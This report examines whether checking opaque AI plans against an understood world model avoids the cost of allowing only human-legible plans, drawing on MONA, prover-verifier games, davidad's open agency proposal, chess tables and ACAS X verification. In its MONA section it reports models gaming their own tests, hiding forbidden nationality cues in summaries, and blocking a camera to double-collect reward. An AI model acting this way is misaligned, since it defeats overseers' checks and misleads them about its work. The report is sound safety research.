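# Does checking AI plans against a world model avoid the capability cost of human-understandable plans?

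## What it costs to allow only plans people understand, and the proposed way round it

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposed designs in which an AI system may act only after a mathematical check has shown, to a stated level of confidence, that the proposed action is acceptable. The check uses a model of how the world works and a formal statement of which outcomes people will accept. One reason to want such a check is a weakness in a simpler safety rule, which lets an AI carry out only plans that people understand. That rule stops many bad plans, but it also rules out every good plan that people cannot follow. If AI systems become much better planners than people, those could be their most valuable plans.

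### Opaque plans and the capability cost

A *plan* is whatever an AI proposes to do. It may be a list of steps, an engineering design, or a *policy*, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation. For a city's water network, a policy might be a neural network that chooses pump settings for any combination of reservoir levels and demand. The *planner* is the AI system that produces plans. A plan is *opaque* if no human reviewer can follow why it would work. A planner that nobody understands can still produce a readable plan, so reviewers have difficulty only when the plan itself is opaque.

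The standard example is a move in the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the grandmaster Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game looked to top players like a blunder. They saw how good it was only after the game. A reviewer who vetoed every move he could not justify would have blocked it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, that a plan people don't understand can score highly for two reasons. The planner may have found something good that people never discovered, or the plan may be bad and lead somewhere so unfamiliar that the score no longer tracks what people want. They see no general reason to expect that people can tell which has happened, or even notice that the question has come up. A cautious reviewer therefore rejects all such plans, including the good ones.

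The *capability cost* of a safety rule is the value people forgo when the rule keeps them from using the best safe plan. Let V be the value of the best safe plan, whether or not anyone can tell that it is safe. Let V_H be the value of the best plan that a human reviewer understands and approves. Let V_M be the value of the best plan accepted by the *verifier*, the procedure that carries out the mathematical check. The capability cost is then V − V_H for human review and V − V_M for the mathematical check. Checking plans against a world model succeeds as a way round the cost of human review if V − V_M is much smaller than V − V_H at equal or lower risk.

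Suppose, for example, that the best safe policy for the water network would save the city 100 million a year, and the best one its engineers can follow would save 60 million. Human review then costs the city 40 million a year in lost savings. If the verifier accepts a policy that saves 90 million, the check costs only 10 million and is better than human review. But if the only policy it accepts is to leave the pumps as they are, the city loses the full 100 million and would have done better with human review. The condition about risk matters because a lax verifier can raise V_M by accepting dangerous plans.

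V_H also varies, rising with the reviewer's time, training and tools. Farquhar and colleagues allow for reviewers who set up prediction markets or commission research projects before they approve an action, and they note that judging a plan is usually easier than devising and executing one. The fair comparison is therefore with the best human review that is feasible, rather than with a quick look at the plan.

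### What the measurements show

This loss of capability is sometimes called the *legibility tax*, a term from OpenAI's work on grade-school mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a language model of the GPT-4 family by rewarding only correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the written solutions grew longer and came to include several ways of solving each problem. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They did well on solutions from early in training, but were slower and less accurate on later ones.

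The second method was a game between two language models. The smaller one, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. In the main runs, it was trained with a thousandth of the computing power used for the larger model, the prover. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played the "helpful" role and with wrong ones when it played the "sneaky" role. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. By the end, the contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the early ones. The helpful prover's accuracy had also risen well above its starting point, but it remained below that of the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues show this gap only in graphs. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60%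 for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone.

The twenty-point loss is large, but it is not quite V − V_H. Every grade-school problem has a solution that an adult can follow, so in this domain the best plan and the best understandable plan are worth the same. The experiment measured how much is lost by training one model to be both right and readable. Kirchner and colleagues had trained the model to make its working, the text it writes on the way to an answer, readable. They warned that their estimate of the trade-off might be too pessimistic, since a second model could rewrite the working afterwards.

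Kim and Lee tried that. They trained a solver for correctness only, froze it, and then trained a separate translator to put its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check, with a penalty for changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, while a single model trained in roughly the manner of Kirchner and colleagues got 22.3%. The models were small and already old (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator), and no human read the translations to see whether they were easier to check. Kim and Lee also concede that the single model may have scored low partly because they gave it no room to reason before it wrote its proof. Still, the result suggests that where a readable justification exists, a planner can probably look for the answer first and the justification second with little loss of capability. The remaining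 loss comes from plans that have no justification short enough for a reviewer to get through, which a translator cannot fix.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", comes closer to the rule itself, because its purpose is to keep an AI to strategies that its overseer understands. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours actions according to the reward they bring now plus all the reward that follows later. An odd first step that pays off ten steps on gets reinforced, whether or not anyone sees the connection. MONA cuts off the later rewards. In situation s the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

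r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will turn out to be. The overseer must make that forecast without looking at what actually followed. An action whose usefulness the overseer cannot see earns no approval, so training gives the agent no reason to take it.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method, MONA, earns less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning almost by definition, and that something like AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult or impossible for it to learn. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because the dangers it guards against were still limited. Their experiments, however, do not measure how much value is lost by allowing only acceptable plans. In one, a language model wrote its own tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary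 training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. MONA scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones, so here the restriction increased value. In another, a model decided on loan applications after first rewriting them to remove the applicant's nationality. In the data the researchers built, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an identical Welsh one, and it was more accurate than MONA. But the rules forbade using nationality, and V counts only acceptable plans. MONA did about as well as any acceptable plan could.

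*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested learned approval in the third MONA environment, a small grid world in which the agent can block a camera and collect its reward twice. The original test used approval that was perfect by construction, and Heath replaced it with approval from simple classifiers trained on examples. The agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time with perfect approval and 11.9% with the best learned approval, with no cheating in either case. This gap is not a reliable measure of how much capability is lost with a mediocre reviewer, because Heath's agents trained for at most about 3,000 steps, while the 99.9% comes from the original runs of around a million. Most settings also had only a single run. Heath thinks the agents had not learned enough, which would also have left them little chance to cheat.

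There is good evidence that requiring readable output can reduce accuracy in training, and some evidence that clever training prevents most of that loss. The evidence that good plans are lost because nobody can follow them is the 37th move and the argument around it. That seems enough to show that the loss is real, but nobody knows how large it would be for drug design or running a power grid.

### Understanding the model instead of the plan

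Go also illustrates a possible way around this problem. Players could not follow AlphaGo's move, but they completely understood the rules that determine who wins, so anyone could rely on the result without following the play that led to it. Farquhar and colleagues similarly say that the move was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. Tasks outside games have no such rules, and guaranteed-safe AI is, roughly, a proposal to write them for each task that matters.

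Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build their designs from three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of what would happen in the world if the AI carried out a given plan. It need not describe everything, only what bears on safety in the task at hand.
- The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in the world model's terms. For automated medical research it might put a ceiling on how harmful a proposed molecule could be.
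- The verifier establishes whether the plan meets the specification according to the world model. Ideally it delivers a proof. Failing that, it may deliver an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that improves as the computer works longer.

Nothing in this list requires anyone to understand the plan, and Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly say the guarantee holds even if the AI system remains uninterpretable. People do have to trust the world model, so ideally they should be able to read and understand it. They also have to agree on the specification, preferably through collective deliberation. They can reuse this work. An engineer who has checked a model of the water network can use it to judge a thousand different pumping policies, whereas a reviewer of plans has to start again with each one.

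The paper argues that such systems could plausibly give strong guarantees and remain competitive with systems that have none. In the terms used above, V_M could come close to V. It is a position paper and reports no experiment that tests this claim. Critics object that a model able to judge superhuman plans would have to be as complex as the plans.

The idea comes from two essays posted online. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposed picturing advanced AI as an "open agency" rather than a single agent that keeps its goals and plans to itself. In an open agency, some models generate many competing plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps under continued monitoring. Any of these roles could go to a very capable model. Separating the roles protects people because each plan faces criticism from outside the system that made it before it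 is carried out. The capability cost remains, however, because an excellent plan would still be rejected if it had no good explanation. In a footnote, Drexler grants that people may be able to interpret such plans only "with caveats", and he adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a post from December 2022, moves from readable plans to a readable model. David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, published it under his online name, davidad. He keeps the separation of roles but puts a formal world model at the centre. AI systems and people build the model together from scientific data, people state their preferences in the model's terms, and a planner then searches for policies that do well against both the model and those preferences. The post rests on four hypotheses, and the claim about human understanding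 depends on two of them.

The *Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis* holds that it is feasible to train a world model that captures enough of the important dynamics, accurately enough for its purpose, and that a group of people can also fully understand, in the way people understand existing science. The purpose he had in mind was to end the period in which somebody might build a catastrophically dangerous AI. He points to MuZero, a later DeepMind game-playing program, as a system that already separates its learned model from the planning that uses it. But MuZero's designers did not train that model to be readable, so he calls his own hypothesis more speculative.

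The *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis* concerns the specification. It holds that people can identify a set of features of possible futures, each scored at zero or below, such that scores near zero on all of them make human survival very likely. It also holds that technology within science's reach can keep every score at zero. This second claim matters because if no feasible plan could satisfy the specification, the verifier would reject every plan and V_M would fall sharply.

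davidad expected that if any of the hypotheses failed, people would find out before deployment, and that the attempt would then be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". For anyone judging a design this is an important sentence. If he is right, a failed design does no harm and simply approves little or nothing of value. The capability cost is then the form that failure takes, and to show that a design is safe settles only half the matter.

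Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic of many safety proposals, restated part of the plan in a comment under the post. His example task is putting two strawberries on a plate that match cell for cell, though not molecule for molecule, with no other large effect on the world. People first make an enormous effort to build a model they can interpret, from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates. They treat it conservatively, as a set of models that they hope includes one close to reality. They then write a mathematical statement that a policy puts the strawberries on the plate and does nothing else of note, with fairly high probability under every model in the set. A capable but untrusted AI searches for a policy and a proof that the statement is true of it.

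The proposal then depends on how wide the set of models is. It must be wide enough that for any treacherous policy, at least one model reveals the treachery, and narrow enough that some useful policy still passes under every model. Soares relayed the idea without defending it. He thought that finding such a policy might amount to building and aligning a powerful AI, and that a strong search process would tend to exploit any gap in the theorem. He also thought that if the method works, there should be a much smaller example of it working, and he reported that Dalrymple agreed.

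### Four ways the cost can return

Together, the hypotheses and Soares's worry about width suggest four places where V_M can fall short of V. This division is the report's own. It leaves out whether the specification captures what people care about, because a mistake there mainly adds risk, and the definition of success already holds risk fixed. For a given design and task, a shortfall in any one of the four places is enough to bring back the capability cost.

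1. *Is the model precise enough to pass good plans?* A cautious model allows for things that could never happen. A plan that would have gone well can then fail the check because of one of them.

2. *Does an understood model of the task exist?* Engineers have good models of pipes and pumps. A plan that works by changing the minds of voters, or that depends on chemistry nobody has worked out, may have no such model to face.

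3. *Can people understand it?* A model can be accurate and still be too large for any group of people to read and vouch for. If they accept it on trust, they are back where they were with the opaque plan.

4. *Can anyone produce the proof?* A plan may be safe according to a good model while every attempt to prove it runs out of time. Another of Dalrymple's hypotheses, Model-Checking Feasibility, is a bet that AI systems will become good enough at guiding the search for such proofs, under a checker whose correctness does not depend on them.

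## How a plan nobody understands is checked against a model people do understand

Suppose a neural network nobody understands has produced a rule for operating a reservoir's only gate, and the town's engineers must decide whether to use the rule.

### A small reservoir

The engineers start by writing the world model. The reservoir starts at level 1. It can stand at level 0, 1 or 2, and it overflows at 3. Each hour, the gate acts before any rain falls. A closed gate releases nothing, an open gate releases one unit, and a wide-open gate releases two units, or whatever is there if the reservoir holds less. Rain then adds 0, 1 or 2 units with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, regardless of how much fell the hour before. The engineers in this example know these probabilities exactly, though real engineers seldom do.

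Next they write the safety specification: the probability of an overflow within two hours must be at most 2%. Dalrymple and colleagues mention probabilistic computation tree logic as one language for such requirements. In that notation, this one is

P≤0.02 [ F≤2 (level = 3) ],

where F≤2 means "at some point within two steps". The engineers could not add a clause about fish downstream, because their model has no fish.

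Now the plan arrives. Here are two that the network might propose, each with a gate setting for every level:

| Level | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | closed | closed |
| 1 | closed | open |
| 2 | open | open |

The verifier calculates each plan's risk. Under Plan A the gate stays closed in the first hour, so there is a 0.1 probability that two units of rain fall and cause an overflow. Otherwise, the second hour starts at level 1 with the gate closed or at level 2 with the gate open. Either way the level is 1 when the rain comes, so there is again a 0.1 probability that two units fall and cause an overflow. The total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, or 19%, and the verifier rejects the plan.

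Plan B empties the reservoir in the first hour, so no amount of rain in the model can make it overflow then. It can overflow in the second hour only if two units of rain fall in the first, raising the level to 2. The gate then lowers the level to 1, and two more units in the second hour would cause an overflow. The risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%, and the verifier accepts the plan.

For larger cases a program does the same sum backwards from the end. Let f_k(s) be the probability of an overflow within k hours, starting from level s, and let g(s) be the amount of water the plan releases at that level. Then f_k(3) = 1 for every k, f_0(s) = 0 for the lower levels, and otherwise

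f_k(s) = Σ_r p(r) · f_{k−1}(s − g(s) + r),

where r is the amount of rain and p(r) its probability. For Plan B with one hour left, the risks at levels 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 0 and 0.1. With two hours left, the risk at level 1 is therefore 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, as before.

The plan enters this formula only through g(s), which here is three numbers. The calculation is the same whether a clerk or a network with a billion parameters chose them, and it doesn't depend on why the gate should be open at level 1.

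Only six plans differ in their effects, since the gate setting makes no difference at level 0, and "open" and "wide open" release the same amount at level 1. This makes the capability cost easy to work out. If the town wants to keep as much water as possible, the best plan that meets the specification is Plan B, which releases an average of 1.4 units over the two hours. Closing the gate at level 2 would save 0.1 units but raise the risk to 4%. The verifier accepts the best safe plan, so V_M equals V and the capability cost is zero. This is possible because the model is exact and the verifier can finish the calculation.

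The specification still has to be right. Plan B has a risk of 2.2% over three hours, so a specification covering one more hour would have ruled it out. A plan that opens the gate wide at level 2 would pass at any horizon, because it always empties the reservoir before the rain.

Most real systems have far too many states for a sum like this. The planner can instead supply its plan with a *certificate*, a proof or bound that a simple program can check. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognize. They say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof. People would need to understand that code but not the proof.

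### Watching the model while the plan runs

The 1% figure describes the model, and it applies to the actual reservoir only while the reservoir behaves as the model describes. The last step is therefore to keep checking the reservoir against the model after the plan has started. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the relevant parts of a world model be open to monitoring at run time. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the model's assumptions about road, weather and traffic still hold. If the assumptions are failing, the car switches to a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions and has to meet fewer safety rules.

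The engineers could do the same. Their backup might be to open the gate wide at every level. That wastes water, but even if the probabilities are wrong, it prevents an overflow as long as no hour brings more than two units of rain.

Monitoring can warn of some failures but not others. Suppose the gate jams. The engineers order it open at level 1, no rain falls, and the level stays at 1. That is impossible under the model, so the engineers know something is wrong, and there may still be time to send a crew. But if three units of rain fall in one hour, the reservoir overflows under every plan, and the first observation that contradicts the model is the overflow itself. To warn of such a storm, a monitor has to track something that changes earlier, such as the reading on an upstream rain gauge.

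Other errors never produce an observation that the model rules out. If two units fall in each of two successive hours, that doesn't refute the model, because under the model it has a 1% probability. The engineers would need a longer record to tell bad luck from wrong probabilities.

In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) makes a related demand of self-driving cars. A car validated under certain conditions must keep determining whether those conditions still hold and what a change in them means for safe driving. Zou doubts that a model trained only to predict can determine what a change means. Such a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing how much less safe the car becomes when its own sensors degrade.

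Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how model error weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved to meet its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If an hourly model is wrong one hour in a hundred, a plan proved for a full day will meet its specification with probability at least 0.99^24, or about 79%.

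### Chess endgame tables

The same kind of check works on chess plans that are far beyond human understanding. For every legal position with a given small set of pieces, an endgame table records who wins with perfect play and usually some measure of how long the win takes. The table is a policy because a player can use it to find a best move in any position it covers. The world model is the rules of chess, which fit on a page. The specification might be that White gives checkmate whatever Black does.

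The longest forced mate in these tables takes 262 moves with six pieces on the board, in an ending of rook and knight against two knights, and 549 moves with seven pieces, in a position found in 2012. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of the long six-piece wins that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned the game yesterday. Experts have also been wrong about which endings can be won. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz proposed that a lone knight could draw against two bishops from a certain defensive position. The tables show that the bishops generally win, in at most 78 moves, so a reviewer who trusted the textbooks would have rejected a winning plan.

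Programs build the tables backwards from checkmate. They first list the positions in which Black is already checkmated, then those in which White can give checkmate at once, then those in which every Black move allows White to do so, and so on. The reservoir calculation also ran backwards, but it used known probabilities for rain, whereas here the opponent may choose any legal move. Leaving open which of several things happens, without giving probabilities, is called *nondeterminism*, and a plan then has to work in every case.

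A second program can check a finished table one entry at a time. If an entry says that White, to move, wins in n moves, counting both sides' moves, the program looks for a legal move to a position marked as won for White in n − 1. If it is Black's turn, Black must have a legal move, and every such move must lead to a position marked as won for White in fewer moves. An entry marked zero must be checkmate under the rules. If all the entries pass, a chain of correct steps connects every claimed win to a checkmate, even if nobody understands why the moves work.

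The checking program has a great deal to get through:

| Pieces on the board | Positions | Size of the tables (Syzygy format) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 MB |
| 5 | 25.9 billion | 980 MB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | about 2,000 TB (estimate) |

In 2012 researchers at Moscow State University finished a nearly complete set of seven-piece tables on a supercomputer. Their version took 140 TB because it used a less compact format and recorded the distance to checkmate. Work on the full set of eight-piece tables continues in 2026, and the complete game, with 32 pieces, is too large to tabulate. The same page of rules applies however many pieces are on the board, so people can understand the model of the whole game, but they can check the best plan exhaustively only near the end of it.

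Even here the model can be wrong for its purpose. Many tables leave out the fifty-move rule, under which a player may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so some of their wins are draws in a tournament. The tables also leave out castling, so one of them did not contain a composer's prize idea, in which White castles with checkmate. These mistakes are easy to find, though, because anyone can compare the program's rules with the official ones.

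### An aircraft collision-avoidance system

ACAS X is a warning system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed TCAS, the system that large passenger aircraft already carried. It tracks other aircraft and, when there is a risk of collision, gives the pilot one of sixteen instructions about vertical speed, called *advisories*, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

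The advisories come from a table of scores. Its designers modelled how two aircraft might move and how likely each movement was. An optimisation program then scored every advisory in every situation, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. The table covers 648,591,384,375 combinations of distance, speed, direction and previous advisory. The designers understood the method that produced the table, but nobody could review its contents, because reading one entry a second would take more than 20,000 years.

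*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) explored how far probabilistic verification, the kind used on the reservoir, could be applied to ACAS X. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the ACAS X developers. They instead wrote a short model of flight without probabilities and compared the table with it.

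The core of their model is three equations:

r′ = −r_v,  h′ = −v,  v′ = a.

Here r is the horizontal distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), r_v is the speed at which that distance closes, h is the intruder's relative height, v is the pilot's own vertical speed relative to the intruder, and a is the pilot's vertical acceleration. The model assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, that the pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn or change its horizontal speed, and that the system knows all positions and speeds perfectly. For most advisories, it also assumes that the pilot starts to comply within five seconds and accelerates towards the advised vertical speed at no less than g/4, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The model leaves open how much harder the pilot accelerates.

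That last allowance means infinitely many possible flight paths. Jeannin and colleagues dealt with them by looking at the slowest climb that still obeys the advisory. If the pilot reacts at once, the height gained after t seconds is

(a/2)t² + vt

until the vertical speed reaches the advised value v_f, and after that it is

v_f t − (v_f − v)²/(2a).

A pilot who obeys can be above this path but never below it. An intruder is therefore safe if, at every moment, it is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the path.

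Suppose an aircraft in level flight gets an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, while an intruder approaches at the same height. With a = g/4, the formula shows that the aircraft gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. If the two are closing at 1,000 feet per second, the advisory is safe when they start more than about 6,050 feet apart. An engineer can follow this argument in a few minutes, and the same argument with different numbers applies to every entry that gives this advisory.

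The team used KeYmaera, a program for building and checking proofs, to prove that no near collision can happen in the model if every advisory meets the condition. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts the human effort behind the ACAS X proof at hundreds of hours and presents a method that works out the safe region automatically. The team had to do the proof only once. After that, checking an entry took simple arithmetic, so a program could check the whole table.

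### What the comparison found

In their 2015 paper, Jeannin and colleagues report that 97.7% of the entries were "safe or unresolvable" for a pilot who reacts after three seconds. This figure combines entries proved safe with unresolvable ones, where no advisory would meet the condition, for instance because the two aircraft are already too close, head-on and at the same height. In the other 2.3%, which they call counterexamples, the table's advisory failed the condition but a different one would have met it.

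Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, counted the unresolvable entries separately and also tried a second, more lenient condition. The first condition required an advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it for ever. But ACAS X can change its advice every second, so the second condition allowed for one later correction. Their counts for a three-second reaction time and middling assumptions about acceleration give these shares:

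| Condition | Met by the table's advisory | Met only by another advisory | Met by no advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe if followed for ever | 95.9% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Safe with one later correction | 98.1% | 0.04% | 1.9% |

The table of advisories was the same in both rows, so most of the counterexamples under the first condition came from a model that was too strict about the future. The remaining 0.04% is still about 280 million entries. The percentages are shares of the table's entries and don't measure the chance that a flight will be safe. Many entries describe aircraft that are miles apart or flying away from each other.

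In some of the counterexamples, the advice was clearly bad. In one, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second, so they will meet in about 22 seconds. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at the same rate. If both continue, they cross in altitude and pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table's advisory was "do not climb". If the pilot obeys, the aircraft gains about 155 feet while levelling off, the intruder descends about 1,110 feet, and they pass 67 feet apart. The cause turned out to be mainly a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

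In a second case the advisory was again "do not climb", but the pilot sped up the climb during the three-second delay before obeying, which put the aircraft on a near-collision course. An instruction to keep climbing would have been less risky. In two other cases the table gave no advisory when it should have. In one, an intruder was 1,000 feet above and 150 feet away horizontally, descending at 3,000 feet per minute. An immediate instruction to descend would have avoided the near collision, but a delay of one second might have been too long. In the other, the aircraft were about seven seconds from meeting at very high speed, and the pilot could have responded too late to a later advisory.

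The comparison found real faults in a plan that nobody could have read through. But the program checked only the points stored in the table, whereas ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring points in flight. For that reason, Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. The program also ignored the corrections that ACAS X makes in the air, for instance near the ground. The comparison took about eight days on ten machines with 48 processor cores each.

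One remedy in the 2015 paper is a form of run-time monitoring, in which ACAS X would test each advisory against the safety condition just before giving it to the pilot and replace any that failed with one that passed. The condition applies to every position in the model, including those between the table's stored points, so the gaps would no longer matter. The monitor would be an extra component in the aircraft, and the guarantee holds only while the model's assumptions hold.

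Later researchers replaced the table with neural networks in ACAS Xu, a version for drones. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues mention about 50 safety-related properties that others have verified for these networks. One is that the network should give no alert if the intruder is distant and much slower. This property specifies the network's output for a given input, so it can be checked without a model of flight, but it doesn't establish that the aircraft will miss each other. Dalrymple and colleagues give this limitation as a reason for having a world model, because without one a verifier can check a system's outputs but not their consequences.

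### Complete rules, known in advance

In chess, the model can't be wrong about how a knight moves, because the rules determine every move an opponent can make. No such rules determine how aircraft fly. Real intruder aircraft turn and change speed, and the first ACAS X proofs don't cover what happens when they do.

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight and treated the encounter as a game between two pilots who make their own decisions. In some versions the intruder can change its vertical speed, and in another it can change direction. For each version they proved that a pilot who starts in the safe region always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the intruder does within its allowed moves. They had to limit how hard the intruder could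 accelerate, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more agile aircraft. The proofs don't show that real intruders stay within that limit.

The proofs also depend on the modeling assumption that the pilot follows the advisory. Jeannin and colleagues attribute the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, to conflicting advice from TCAS and air traffic control. A proof that an advisory is safe to follow doesn't cover a pilot who follows the controller's instructions instead.

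A monitor can at least check an assumption that appears in the model. If the model assumes that the intruder flies straight, for example, equipment on board can detect when it starts to turn. But the monitor won't check for a controller on the radio if the engineers never thought about one.

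## Whether the world model must be as complex as the plans

With chess and ACAS X, the world model was far easier to understand than the plan. Critics doubt this would hold for the plans people most want from a superhuman planner, because they expect that any model able to judge those plans would be as complex as the plans themselves.

Dalrymple and colleagues explain their hope by comparing their strategy with another, which is to extract a readable policy from a trained network and prove things about that policy directly, with no separate world model. This second strategy may be easier where nobody can build a good world model, but it may also be harder, because a policy can be more complex than the world it acts in. The rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well, and Euclid's axioms are much easier to write down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them.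 Dalrymple and colleagues write that whether models or policies are easier to make readable in a given domain is "ultimately an empirical question".

Both examples are favourable ones, because the rules of chess cover every effect a move can have, while a world model may omit some effects of a real-world plan.

### The objection at its strongest

The definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the safety specification. Suppose the town lets its network move the reservoir gate every few seconds instead of once an hour. A policy that slams the gate open and shut might look safe in a model that contains only rain and water levels, but the pressure surges might burst a pipe. To reject the policy, the engineers need a model that includes pressure. Another policy might cause damage through metal fatigue, riverbank erosion, or something no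 engineer has thought of.

This can happen even if the planner isn't malicious. If rapid switching saves a little water in the model, and the model leaves out the burst pipe, a strong search for good plans will tend to find rapid switching.

So the model must represent every mechanism through which a plan could do harm. The planner's plans may use mechanisms that the modellers don't know about. A model that could judge those plans would need all the planner's relevant knowledge, and people who can't follow the plans would be unlikely to follow the model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say that a robust check on whether a chatbot's advice is harmful would need a very detailed world model, because the harm may depend on many kinds of facts about the world.

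*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. Here the purpose is to judge whatever the planner proposes, so the relevant properties depend on what the planner can do. Engineers can reduce the number of relevant properties by limiting what a plan controls. For example, a network that may only pick one of three gate settings once an hour can't burst a pipe by rapid switching. The limit also rules out any good plan that needs rapid switching. This is a capability cost, but the engineers chose it and can roughly estimate it.

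### Four meanings of "complex"

The two sides can easily talk past each other, because "complex" can mean at least four things here:

- *Shortest description*: the length of the shortest computer program that produces the object.
- *Computation*: the amount of calculation needed to work the object out.
- *Range of mechanisms*: how many different ways of affecting the world it covers.
- *Human effort*: how much work it takes a person to understand it.

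Chess scores very differently on these:

| Meaning | The rules of chess | A perfect way of playing |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest description | A short program | A slightly longer program |
| Computation, starting from the rules | None | Far beyond any existing computer |
| Range of mechanisms | Every legal move | Only the moves it uses |
| Human effort | An afternoon | Beyond grandmasters even in some endings |

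### Plans can be short to describe and slow to work out

A program for perfect play in chess need only be slightly longer than the rules, even though the seven-piece endgame tables alone take up 18.4 terabytes. Given enough time, a short program that contains the rules can rebuild those tables from scratch, and the same is true of plans in general.

Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Chaitin, in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory*, defined this measure for programs that mark their own end, so that a computer can read several in a row and tell where each one stops. Now write a planning program that reads a model M and a goal G, where the goal includes the safety specification. It goes through every possible plan in a fixed order, calculates how well each does in the model, and prints the best one. If there is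 a tie, it prints the first. This program is the same for every model and goal, so its length is a constant, c. If P is the plan it prints, then

K(P) ≤ K(M) + K(G) + c.

The plan's shortest description is never much longer than those of the model and the goal together, because a planning program a few pages long can compute the plan from them. This holds if there are finitely many plans and the program can calculate each one's score exactly, as it can for chess and the reservoir.

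The inequality also supports the critics, because it implies that if the goal is simple and the best plan needs a very long description, the model needs one too. For example, the best plan under a two-page model can't contain a library's worth of unrelated facts.

But the inequality covers only the plan that is best *according to the model*. A planner may use information that the model leaves out and still submit a plan that passes the check. Suppose the town makes electricity from the water it releases, and the planner is good at forecasting electricity prices. Many release schedules keep the risk of an overflow below 2%. The verifier would accept any of them, so the planner can submit the most profitable one without the engineers' model having to include prices. Now suppose the planner is also good at forecasting rain and proposes to keep the gate shut because the next few hours will be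 dry. If the model doesn't contain the forecast, the verifier will reject this plan even though it is safe.

The world model therefore has to contain the knowledge that makes a plan safe, but it can leave out knowledge that only makes the plan valuable. That helps a great deal with the reservoir, where the model can leave out electricity sales. It may not help much with a new drug, because the same chemistry determines both the benefit and the harm.

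The hope behind guaranteed-safe AI must therefore be that plans take a great deal of work to derive and follow while the model doesn't, rather than that plans have much longer shortest descriptions than models. The physicist Charles Bennett defined a measure of the work needed to derive an object, which he calls *logical depth* in *Complexity in the Universe*. It is roughly the number of computing steps in the object's most plausible history. Suppose a computer runs random programs, and some of them print an object x. Bennett calls x "t deep with b bits confidence" if programs that finish within t steps account for less than 1/2^b of the total probability of printing x. For b = 20, that is less than one in a million.

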